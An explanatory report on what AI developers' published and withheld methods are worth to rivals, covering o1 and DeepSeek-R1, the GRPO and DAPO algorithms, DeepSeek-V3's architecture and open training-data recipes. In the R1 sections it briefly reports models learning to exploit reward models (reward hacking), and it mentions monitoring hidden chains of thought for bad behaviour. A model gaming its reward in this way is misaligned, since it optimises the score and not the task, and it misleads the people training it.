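Efficiency varied much more among smaller models. Besides the 61-fold gap between developers, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency, after allowing for developer and date. Even a company with good methods evidently can't apply them equally well every time. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score also fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own technology contributed about equally to that drop. A detailed GPT-4 report might therefore have helped companies building small models more than it helped OpenAI's closest rivals.

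The study has several weaknesses as evidence about OpenAI's secrets. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no advantage. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise, so the study is least informative about the companies that disclose least. It also relies on one website's guesses about the compute behind many closed models. When Mertens and colleagues removed those models, DeepSeek-V3 became the top model and the contribution of compute fell from 2.9 to 1.5, though it remained the largest contribution.

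The main results also depend on one benchmark. A second analysis, using difficult maths problems, found a similar result at the frontier, where compute explained about three quarters of performance, but it found larger gains from shared progress. More importantly, the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 index points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 a year for other models. Compute may not be as dominant in this newer period.

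Finally, the gains that the regression attributes to compute also depend on know-how. A developer can't use thousands of times more compute without learning to keep the training run stable and efficient, and OpenAI described its infrastructure as a central challenge of GPT-4.

### What inside information is worth

Employees know what the reports leave out, so the value of their knowledge is another measure of what secrecy protects. Shlegeris compared having access to one company's private information with knowing in advance what outsiders will know. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the advance knowledge came from 2.5 months ahead, and company staff he asked gave similar answers.

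He gives several reasons for such a low figure. Employees learn mainly about their own company, and rumours spread to well-connected outsiders anyway. Models with public weights are not far behind, even though their developers have less compute. He considers secrets about algorithms and architecture the least important kind for his purposes. He would learn more from how companies train models to behave safely, but they publish very little about that.

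Shlegeris, though, was trying to make AI safer, not to build a competing model. A table of learning rates would be nearly useless to him but could save a rival weeks. He also acknowledges that many open models learned partly from the outputs of closed ones, so the open developers' methods may be further behind than one would guess from their models' scores.

Others regard algorithmic secrets as a decisive national asset. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading American laboratories were developing the key methods for human-level AI, and that China could stay competitive by stealing them. On this view, a secret method is most valuable to a country that can't buy enough chips.

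The MIT results support part of each position. If compute determines who leads, a method that triples effective compute is valuable to a country short of chips. But a threefold gain is small compared with the 5,000-fold growth in compute at the frontier, so a single secret would rarely be decisive. Many secrets together might be decisive, as might one that led to a new way to improve models. Shlegeris himself expects inside information to become much more valuable if AI begins to speed up AI research, since a company with a clear lead could then keep its best models private for longer.

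### How withholding spread

Within two months of OpenAI's report, Google released one on PaLM 2 that also withheld the model's size and architecture, as Carlini and colleagues note. By February 2024, Albergotti wrote in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (2024), Google was sharing little about how its Gemini models worked, and Anthropic published its safety research but withheld findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Albergotti called Meta "the lone outlier" because it still published its research and released Llama's weights. The change affected academics, many of whom had relied on companies' papers for insights they lacked the computing power to find themselves.

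Google DeepMind later restricted research papers as well as model reports. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former researchers, that the stricter rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that one researcher could no longer imagine the company publishing the transformer papers "for general use". At the field's estimated pace of improvement, a paper can lose much of its competitive value during a six-month delay.

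Safety information also arrived late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in early 2025 and published a six-page model card three weeks later. British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a commitment to governments and complained that the card lacked detail about outside testing, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Competition is a weaker reason for delaying safety results than for withholding a model's architecture.

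Meta also became less open, but more slowly. Its later Llama reports gave less detail about data than the first, and in April 2026 it launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, such as Alibaba and xAI. Training data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, as in the GPT-4 report. Major American developers tended to score near the middle. Wan suggests that they want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

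OpenAI's position softened slightly. In early 2025, when asked about releasing weights and research, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history", according to Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says they've been on the wrong side*. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this was not its highest priority. That August the company released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but kept those of its strongest models private.

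## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: a result without a method, then the method

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It published striking test results but very little about how it had trained the model, so developers who wanted a reasoning model of their own knew only that one could be built. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores, and published its weights and a paper describing a method they could follow. A longer version of the paper appeared in the journal *Nature* in September 2025.

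### What OpenAI disclosed

Reasoning models write out their working, which developers call a chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had improved o1's chain of thought through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. It also published two charts showing that accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths exam for American high school students, rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning and as the model used more compute to think about each question. The charts were probably the most valuable part of the announcement to rivals, because they suggested that anyone who found the method could keep improving a model by using more compute.

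With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent. o1's score rose to 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93 percent when it ranked 1,000 answers with "a learned scoring function". OpenAI used a similar function to help choose which programs to submit in a coding contest.

OpenAI did not name its reinforcement learning algorithm, explain how it decided which attempts to reward, or say how much data or compute it used. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples but showed users only summaries. Its reasons for hiding the full text included user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the hidden text for signs of bad behaviour.

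### Guesses about the method

Many of the guesses drew on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go. AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning with tree search, which treats possible moves as branches and explores the most promising ones further. A language model could search in the same way, with reasoning steps in place of moves. Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* introduces o1 as the most general combination so far of language models and AlphaGo-style learning. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati also thought that o1 probably learned much as AlphaGo did, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Subbarao Kambhampati* (2025). A set of study notes, *OpenAI o1*, described how o1's "search traces" could become training data for later versions.

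Another candidate was the process reward model, a separate network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This was a reasonable guess because Hunter Lightman of the o1 team had led earlier OpenAI research on the technique.

Other outsiders suspected a simpler method. *o1 a technical primer* proposed that o1 used no explicit search algorithm and that reinforcement learning had made it better at exploring alternatives within a single chain of thought. In December 2024, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argued that the way OpenAI presented the launch had made people think o1 actively searched.

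OpenAI's announcement may have misled people without containing anything false. The scoring function it mentioned ranked finished answers, but a reader could easily assume that a similar function had judged individual steps during training. Hints seem most likely to mislead when they mention a component without explaining where it fits, especially if readers can guess a place for it from a famous earlier system. Nobody has measured how much compute outsiders used on the wrong ideas.

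### What DeepSeek tried without success

DeepSeek tried both popular ideas early in R1's development and gave up on them. *DeepSeek-R1* explains why (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

Process reward models had several problems. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels are too slow to produce at scale. The model in training also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking), and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more compute.

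Tree search failed for other reasons. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so DeepSeek limited how far each branch could extend, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value model to estimate how promising a partial answer was, and this model was hard to train. AlphaGo had improved by repeatedly training its value model on the results of its own search, but DeepSeek could not make this work.

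These failures show that a team could reach similar scores without either technique in training, though they do not reveal what OpenAI did. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, and OpenAI had used its scoring function for the same purpose.

A published failure saves readers the experiments they would otherwise have run, provided they would have got the same result. This may help most when a team can run only a few large experiments. But it can also discourage people from trying an idea that would have worked for them. Guo and colleagues warn against reading too much into their failures, and their own results support the warning. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME for their early models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, so they recommend starting with a large model. Yet in another experiment, a 7-billion-weight model specialised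 in maths reached 22.3 percent on AIME through reinforcement learning, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9 percent.

Tree search has since returned in *DeepSearch* (2025), which describes a training method that combines it with automatically checked answers. The method compares unfinished branches across the whole tree and extends a promising one, instead of starting from the root each time and working down.

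Others have not always repeated DeepSeek's caution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches that R1's self-correction would not have emerged under step-by-step rewards, a stronger claim than DeepSeek made. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs R1's development as a graph that includes the two failed approaches.

### The R1 recipe

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which it had released in December 2024. It did not train the model on worked examples first. A program checked each answer, comparing maths results with the known solution and running code against tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its final answer. It used no neural reward model at this stage because of the risk of reward hacking.

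R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and its chains of thought grew much longer. But the model mixed English with Chinese, was hard to read and did poorly on general tasks such as writing. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages to fix these faults. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, measures preferences between answers to general requests.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
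|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand readable examples, made by cleaning up R1-Zero's answers | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning samples selected from an earlier stage | 78.1 | 62.1 |
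| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3, with checked answers and reward models for helpfulness and safety | 79.8 | 87.6 |

These scores show what each stage contributed, which most technical reports don't reveal. Reinforcement learning with checked answers already produced nearly all of the maths ability in R1-Zero, and the later stages mainly made the model pleasant to use. DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

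Even a clear description can lose details as others repeat it. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the large fine-tuning stage as continuing from the preceding model, but according to Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek went back to the base model for this stage.

DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, about a twentieth of the cost of training DeepSeek-V3. That figure leaves out earlier experiments on a smaller model. Since anyone could download the DeepSeek-V3 base model, a group with a moderate budget could try the recipe without paying for pretraining.

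### How GRPO scores a group of answers

R1 was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. R1's main novelty was the evidence that GRPO, simple rewards and a strong base model were enough.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward r. GRPO then calculates an advantage A for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

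A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

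Training makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. If three answers were correct, each would have an advantage of only +0.58 and the wrong one would have −1.73, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four were correct or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. Training tries to maximise the average over the group of

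min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so moving ρ beyond those limits in the direction the advantage favours does not increase the objective. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance.

The older algorithm PPO uses a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the eventual reward. GRPO replaces this network with the group's average reward, which saves memory and compute. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning.

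### DAPO and the missing details

In *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on AIME after applying reinforcement learning to the same model, but the team's first attempt with ordinary GRPO reached only 30.

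Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details, and noted that other groups had had similar trouble. They then found changes that raised the score to 50 in half the training steps DeepSeek had used.

| Change, added to those above it | Problem | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning earned a penalty for being long | 36 |
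| Raise the upper clipping limit | The model settled too early on a narrow range of answers | 38 |
| Increase the penalty gradually near the length limit | Answers grew too long | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | Each token in a long answer counted for less | 42 |
| Drop questions that the model always or never gets right | The whole group had zero advantage | 50 |

The starting model scored close to zero, so the published method recovered about 30 of DeepSeek's 47 points, or 64 percent. This is only a rough measure of how complete the description was. The ByteDance-led team trained on 17,000 maths questions, while DeepSeek also used code and science, so differences in data may explain some of the gap. The gain from each change may also depend on the order in which the team made the changes.

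The clipping limit may have been one of the missing details. With the usual setting of ε = 0.2, if a promising token has a probability of 0.01, the training objective gives no further benefit for raising it above 0.012 in one update. Yu and colleagues raised the upper ε to 0.28, which moves that ceiling to 0.0128. In the longer version of their paper, Guo and colleagues call the clipping setting crucial and give a value of 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. That value would let the same token reach 0.11. It also removes the lower limit, because the minimum ratio of new to old probability becomes 1 − 10 = −9, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative.

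The complaint about missing details suggests that DeepSeek's January version did not include this clipping value. The value may not explain the gap, though, because DeepSeek gives no clipping value for the 32-billion-weight model that scored 47. Yu and colleagues also kept the lower limit at 0.2, believing that a looser one would drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. Both approaches worked, so someone reproducing the method may not need the original settings.

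Yu and colleagues published their results about two months after R1's release. If they began when DeepSeek's paper appeared, the omissions delayed a well-equipped team by two months at most. Groups with less experience might have taken much longer, because small differences in data or settings can grow as training proceeds. Rising rewards are also a poor guide to progress, because Yu's team found that the final reward on training questions often had little relation to accuracy on new ones. They therefore also tracked the length and variety of the answers. They released their code and data, which spared later groups much of this work.

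DeepSeek's longer paper also has gaps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. This implies about 208,000 questions, but the paper lists about 88,000 reasoning questions. The paper's statement about releasing the training data gives the web address as "xxx".

### How far the demonstration carried

Several companies built reasoning models before DeepSeek published its report on R1. Alibaba had already released QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50 percent on AIME in DeepSeek's comparison, and Google had announced a "thinking" version of Gemini. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its report on Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot had scaled up reinforcement learning without tree search or process reward models.

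Kimi k1.5 is good evidence that developers could discover the simple approach without DeepSeek's paper. It isn't evidence that they could have done so as quickly without o1, because Moonshot, like DeepSeek, had seen OpenAI's announcement. Moonshot and DeepSeek may also have had other sources in common, such as earlier papers and conversations between researchers.

DeepSeek may have been close to the method before o1 appeared. Its paper describes the experiment with the 7-billion-weight maths model as taking place "prior to the launch" of o1, but the sentence could mean only that Alibaba had released the base model by then. The experiment was meant to show that reasoning could develop in a model that had not seen o1's outputs. If DeepSeek had run it before September 2024, it would have learned less from OpenAI's announcement about whether the approach worked and more about how far it could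 go.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats an unconfirmed report that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and calls it plausible. If true, the report suggests that a leading rival needed little more than the announcement, though two weeks is so short that Anthropic had probably done much of the work already.

Epoch AI compares o1 with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team began building a similar program, RoseTTAFold, after DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 but before it published the full method. Both teams published their papers on 15 July 2021, about seven months after the demonstration.

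| | AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the CASP14 competition | 90.2% | 80.3% |
| Estimated training compute (operations) | 3 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 |

The academics came close with about half the compute, but they had more to go on than proof that it could be done. DeepMind had told them that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare related protein sequences, predicted the structure in one continuous process, and had a component designed to handle rotations in space. They did not know the exact architecture, loss functions or training techniques.

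Without a score for the methods the academics already had, we cannot calculate how much of the gain they recovered. The example still suggests that a skilled team can make substantial progress with a demonstration and a rough outline, but may need either the details or more time to gain the last ten points.

The two cases differ in how easily a newcomer could test ideas. With o1, anyone with a capable base model could try reinforcement learning on maths problems and check the answers automatically. OpenAI had withheld its training method, but much of what a rival needed was already public, including the GRPO algorithm.

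Developers still have expensive work to do after seeing a demonstration. Epoch AI points out that even a company that learned a method immediately might need three months to train a new model, while the leader kept improving. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying others' ideas hasn't removed the need for research. Epoch AI doubts that such copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

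### DeepSeek-V3's architecture

R1 also depended on the efficiency of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways to reduce the cost of training and running that model.

Compressed attention memory, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model uses while generating text. An ordinary transformer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. This store grows with every token, so it becomes very large during a long chain of thought. For each token in each layer, DeepSeek-V3 instead stores a small key that records the token's position and one short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the keys and values.

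DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads with 128 numbers each. Ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128, or 32,768, numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek-V3 stores 512 for the compressed list and 64 for the position key, or 576 in total, which is about 57 times fewer. DeepSeek reports that quality stays comparable.

Expert routing reduces computation. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Some experts process every token, while a router selects the others that best match it. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with an extra penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse.

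DeepSeek's gentler solution adds an adjustable number to each expert's matching score. It lowers that number slightly when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is underused. The number affects which experts the router chooses but not how much weight their outputs receive.

DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take less memory and speed up calculation, but their rounding errors can harm training. DeepSeek reports that it was the first to show 8-bit training working for an extremely large model.

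DeepSeek-V3's main training run and later stages cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and trial runs. By the usual approximation, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. That is about a twelfth of the estimate for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, based on its planned size and token count. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed that model on most of DeepSeek's tests. The comparison doesn't show how much each technique saved, and better data may account for some of the difference.

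Other developers adopted parts of the design within months. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025 with about a trillion weights, uses latent attention and an overall architecture close to DeepSeek-V3's. Zhipu's GLM-4.5, released the same month, uses DeepSeek's method to balance its experts. Researchers also worked on adding latent attention to models built without it. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers on this.

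Similarity alone is weak evidence of copying. *LIMINAL* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 4, like DeepSeek's models, uses a mixture of experts, but Google had published such models years before DeepSeek did.

DeepSeek released the model's weights and the code for running it as well as its report, so an engineer could also learn the attention design and the layout of the experts from those files. The report was more important for techniques used only in training, such as adjusting the router and keeping 8-bit calculations accurate. A developer with similar chips could use these techniques directly, but one with different hardware would have to adapt them.

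### Open methods in 2026

The strongest open-weight developers still disclose much more than OpenAI did about o1, but they rarely publish everything needed to repeat the work. Türkoğlu found that the missing information is usually about the data mixture. The R1 paper fits this pattern, since it describes the training stages in detail but gives incomplete information about the data.

Some companies have also become less willing to release their best weights. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Alibaba still released most of its models openly but kept the strongest private, as it had since mid-2024. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" in July 2024, but the company later turned to a closed model and promised open versions "eventually". Without the weights, outsiders depend much more on what a developer chooses to write.

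R1 encouraged openness. Several Chinese developers released open models after it, and Baidu, which had long been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as one reason for opening ERNIE 4.5. But a developer with little compute has a commercial reason to withhold its methods, because the largest American companies can also read its reports. A technique that makes training cheaper may help them as much as it helps the developer.

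## Open data recipes: what a disclosed training mixture is worth

Developers of open-weight models leave out training data more often than any other part of the recipe. Since 2024, several groups have published their whole process for turning web pages into training text, along with the text itself. They also train the same model on different data, and the results give some idea of what a rival could gain from the details that other developers withhold.

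### From web page to training text

The Allen Institute documented every step for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages.

| Step | What it does | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Strips out page code to leave the text | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filtering | Drops spam, adult sites, text in other languages, and very short or very long pages | 38.8 billion |
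| Removing exact copies | Keeps one copy of each identical page | 12.8 billion |
| Removing near-copies | Keeps the latest of several almost identical pages | 9.8 billion |
| Removing repeated passages | Cuts recurring text, such as headers and footers | 9.7 billion |

A classifier then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, and another gave each page a quality score. To choose the proportions, the team trained many models of only 30 million weights on different mixtures. They fitted equations that predicted test performance from the mixture, then picked the mixture predicted to perform best. That mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within each topic, they discarded the worst pages and repeated the best up to seven times.

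The final pretraining mixture was 76 percent web pages, 14 percent academic PDFs and 7 percent code. Most of the rest was mathematical web pages.

Developers save their most concentrated material for late in training. Olmo 3's late-stage mixture was less than 2 percent of the total but included worked reasoning, maths, code and question answering. During this stage, the smaller model's average maths score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9. Further training on any text might have produced some of that improvement. To isolate the effect of a new source, the team compared short runs that included it with runs on web text alone. In one test, artificial reasoning problems raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered the MMLU score from 55.2 to 53.7.

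### Four levels of disclosure

A developer can reveal any of these things about its data:

| Disclosure | Example | What the reader must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Names of sources | "Common Crawl, Wikipedia and GitHub" | Choose filters and proportions, then process the text |
| Proportions | GPT-3's table of shares | Bring each source to a similar quality |
| Filtering method | The rules, classifier and code | Obtain the raw text and run the process |
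| The data | Olmo 3's training files | Train a model |

Developers don't always disclose them in this order. Some describe a filter in detail without naming the sources they applied it to.

### DataComp-LM: changing only the data

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a contest in which entrants change only the training data. They supplied 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixed the training code and settings for models of 412 million to 6.9 billion weights. Entrants choose which text to keep, train a model on it and run 53 tests. Small training runs were informative about larger ones. Across ten datasets, the scores of models with 1.4 billion weights had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the largest models.

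The team also ran 416 experiments of its own. These are some of the results for the 1.4-billion-weight model, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score:

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules and removal of copies only | 27.5 |
| Most-linked pages | 26.1 |
| A language model's opinion of each page | 28.6 |
| Text that a small model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

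The winner, fastText, is a simple program that scores a page by its words and word pairs. Li and colleagues trained it to recognise pages resembling either a collection of instructions with answers or popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They kept the top-scoring 10 percent of pages.

The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. In tests with the largest model, this filter scored 41.0, but the same program scored only 37.5 when trained on examples like those OpenAI used for GPT-3. RefinedWeb, a public dataset made without such a classifier, scored 36.9. A report that mentions a quality classifier but not its training examples may therefore leave out most of what a reader needs.

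Mixture proportions also transferred poorly, improving the score only with the weaker of two web datasets. Li and colleagues combined web text with books, Wikipedia, code and other sources in the proportions from Meta's first Llama report. This raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text came from C4, an older dataset, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when they used their own filtered text.

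The final DataComp-LM model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 63.7 percent on MMLU with 6.6 times less compute than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which scored 66.2. This comparison overstates the value of the data, because Llama 3 8B still scored slightly higher and Meta had trained it far past the point where extra text is a good use of compute. A fairer test trained the same model separately on two datasets. It scored 38.3 on MMLU after 140 billion tokens of the DataComp-LM data, and 37.3 after 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another filtered public dataset. By that measure, the better data halved the compute needed to reach a similar score.

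### FineWeb: testing each choice

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face created FineWeb-Edu. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), they tested each data-processing step separately. For each version of the data, they trained two identical 1.71-billion-parameter models on different random samples and averaged the scores. In all, they trained more than 70 models using about 80,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $160,000 at $2 an hour.

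Extracting text from the original pages worked better than using Common Crawl's ready-made text, which contained too many menus. Removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots together deleted up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots but hardly improved the model. The team then trained separate models on the text kept and the text removed from one 2013 snapshot. The kept text was worse, with more adverts and keyword lists. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately gave better results and left five times as much text.

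Ettinger and colleagues later removed duplicates across all their snapshots and still built a strong dataset, perhaps because they then deliberately repeated the best pages. A reader who copies one step from a report may get a bad result because that step depended on another.

Penedo and colleagues also improved on an old rule from C4 that dropped every line that didn't end in punctuation, which worked but removed about 30 percent of the text. They compared more than 50 statistics for good and bad pages, tested 16 filters and kept three. Together these removed 22 percent of the text and raised the average score by about 1 percent.

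FineWeb-Edu was built using an idea that Meta and Microsoft had applied to private datasets. A Llama model rated 460,000 pages for educational value, and a classifier that needs much less compute was then trained to imitate its ratings. The classifier selected 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. With the same amount of training, the filtered data raised MMLU scores from 33 to 37 percent and scores on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best public dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion. The general idea was enough for a capable team to build its own version without Meta's or Microsoft's data.

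### Rebuilding datasets from a description

Ettinger and colleagues measured more directly how much a published method transfers. They wanted to use several datasets in which a language model had rewritten web pages or code, but the licences were too restrictive, so they followed the published methods with other models and compared the gains in test scores.

| Original dataset | Test | Gain from original | Gain from rebuilt version | Share recovered |
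|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwallowMath | MATH | 16.0 | 18.5 | 116% |
| SwallowMath | GSM8K | 24.5 | 27.4 | 112% |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max | MATH | 7.0 | 8.0 | 114% |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max | GSM8K | 13.3 | 13.0 | 98% |
| SwallowCode | HumanEval | 10.3 | 5.0 | 49% |

The maths datasets kept almost all of their benefit when rebuilt, while the code dataset lost half. Its gain rose to 13.5 when the team used two and a half times as much of it. These are favourable cases, because the source text was public and, for SwallowMath, so was the exact prompt. The new version of SwallowMath was also larger than the original. Still, the results suggest that a complete description can be nearly as useful as the data to a team that has the raw text and a good model to process it.

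### Olmo 3's sixfold saving

Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with about a sixth of the training tokens. The updated version, Olmo 3.1, beat Qwen3 on seven of 16 tests and lost on nine. It scored higher on a 2025 maths exam (78.1 against 70.9) but lower on difficult science questions (57.5 against 67.3).

The sixfold figure reflects more than the data recipe. Other models wrote much of the data Olmo 3 was trained on late in training. The team labels more than half of the late-stage mixture synthetic, including reasoning by Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In post-training, Olmo 3 was trained on long solutions by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then on pairs of answers by a strong and a weak Qwen3 model. The token count leaves out the compute used to train those models, so Epoch AI treats six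 as an upper limit on the efficiency gained from the methods in the paper. The data's share is smaller still, because the two models also differ in architecture and training.

### Faster training or a better model

Several writers think data accounts for most recent progress in training methods. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience in the field that better data "utterly dwarfed" most changes to model design. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misleading name because the term also covers improvements in data.

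*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests the claim in its title by combining model designs from 2019 onwards with public datasets from the same years. The results suggest that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from data, though the essay calls this a naive interpretation. One complication is that the 2019 dataset had only about 9 billion tokens, so later datasets were larger as well as cleaner.

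*Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) trains the same 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in every run, so differences in model size or token count don't affect the comparison. Its best cleaning method raised the average score by about 4 points over raw text, to 44.1. On MMLU, the best method gained 18.6 points and a weaker one only 5.1. An AI system designed these methods, so developers may now need each other's reports less to find good ones.

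Better data may matter less as compute grows. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes data that raises the best performance a model can reach from data that only helps it reach the same performance sooner. It finds that selecting data can raise the best performance only by correcting a mismatch between the training text and the tasks the developer cares about. That mismatch can be large. In Olmo 3's experiments, a model trained on a late-stage mixture without maths, code or reasoning data scored 27.5 on maths, while one trained on a mixture that concentrated on them scored 60.8.

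For general web text, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with enough compute, no existing filter is likely to beat unfiltered Common Crawl. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) finds that up to ten passes through heavily filtered text could beat a single pass through the ten-times-larger dataset it was filtered from. The results are compatible if filtering helps at ordinary compute budgets but loses its advantage at extreme ones. In that case, a published filter is worth most to developers with little compute.

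### What the large developers say

Most large developers reveal less than these open projects. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) is fairly informative about method. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, extracted text from PDFs with one of its own models, generated maths and code with others, and tuned the mixture on small trial models. But the report doesn't give the proportions or list the sources. DeepSeek's report on V3 gives the total number of tokens and states that the share of maths and code had increased, but doesn't give that share.

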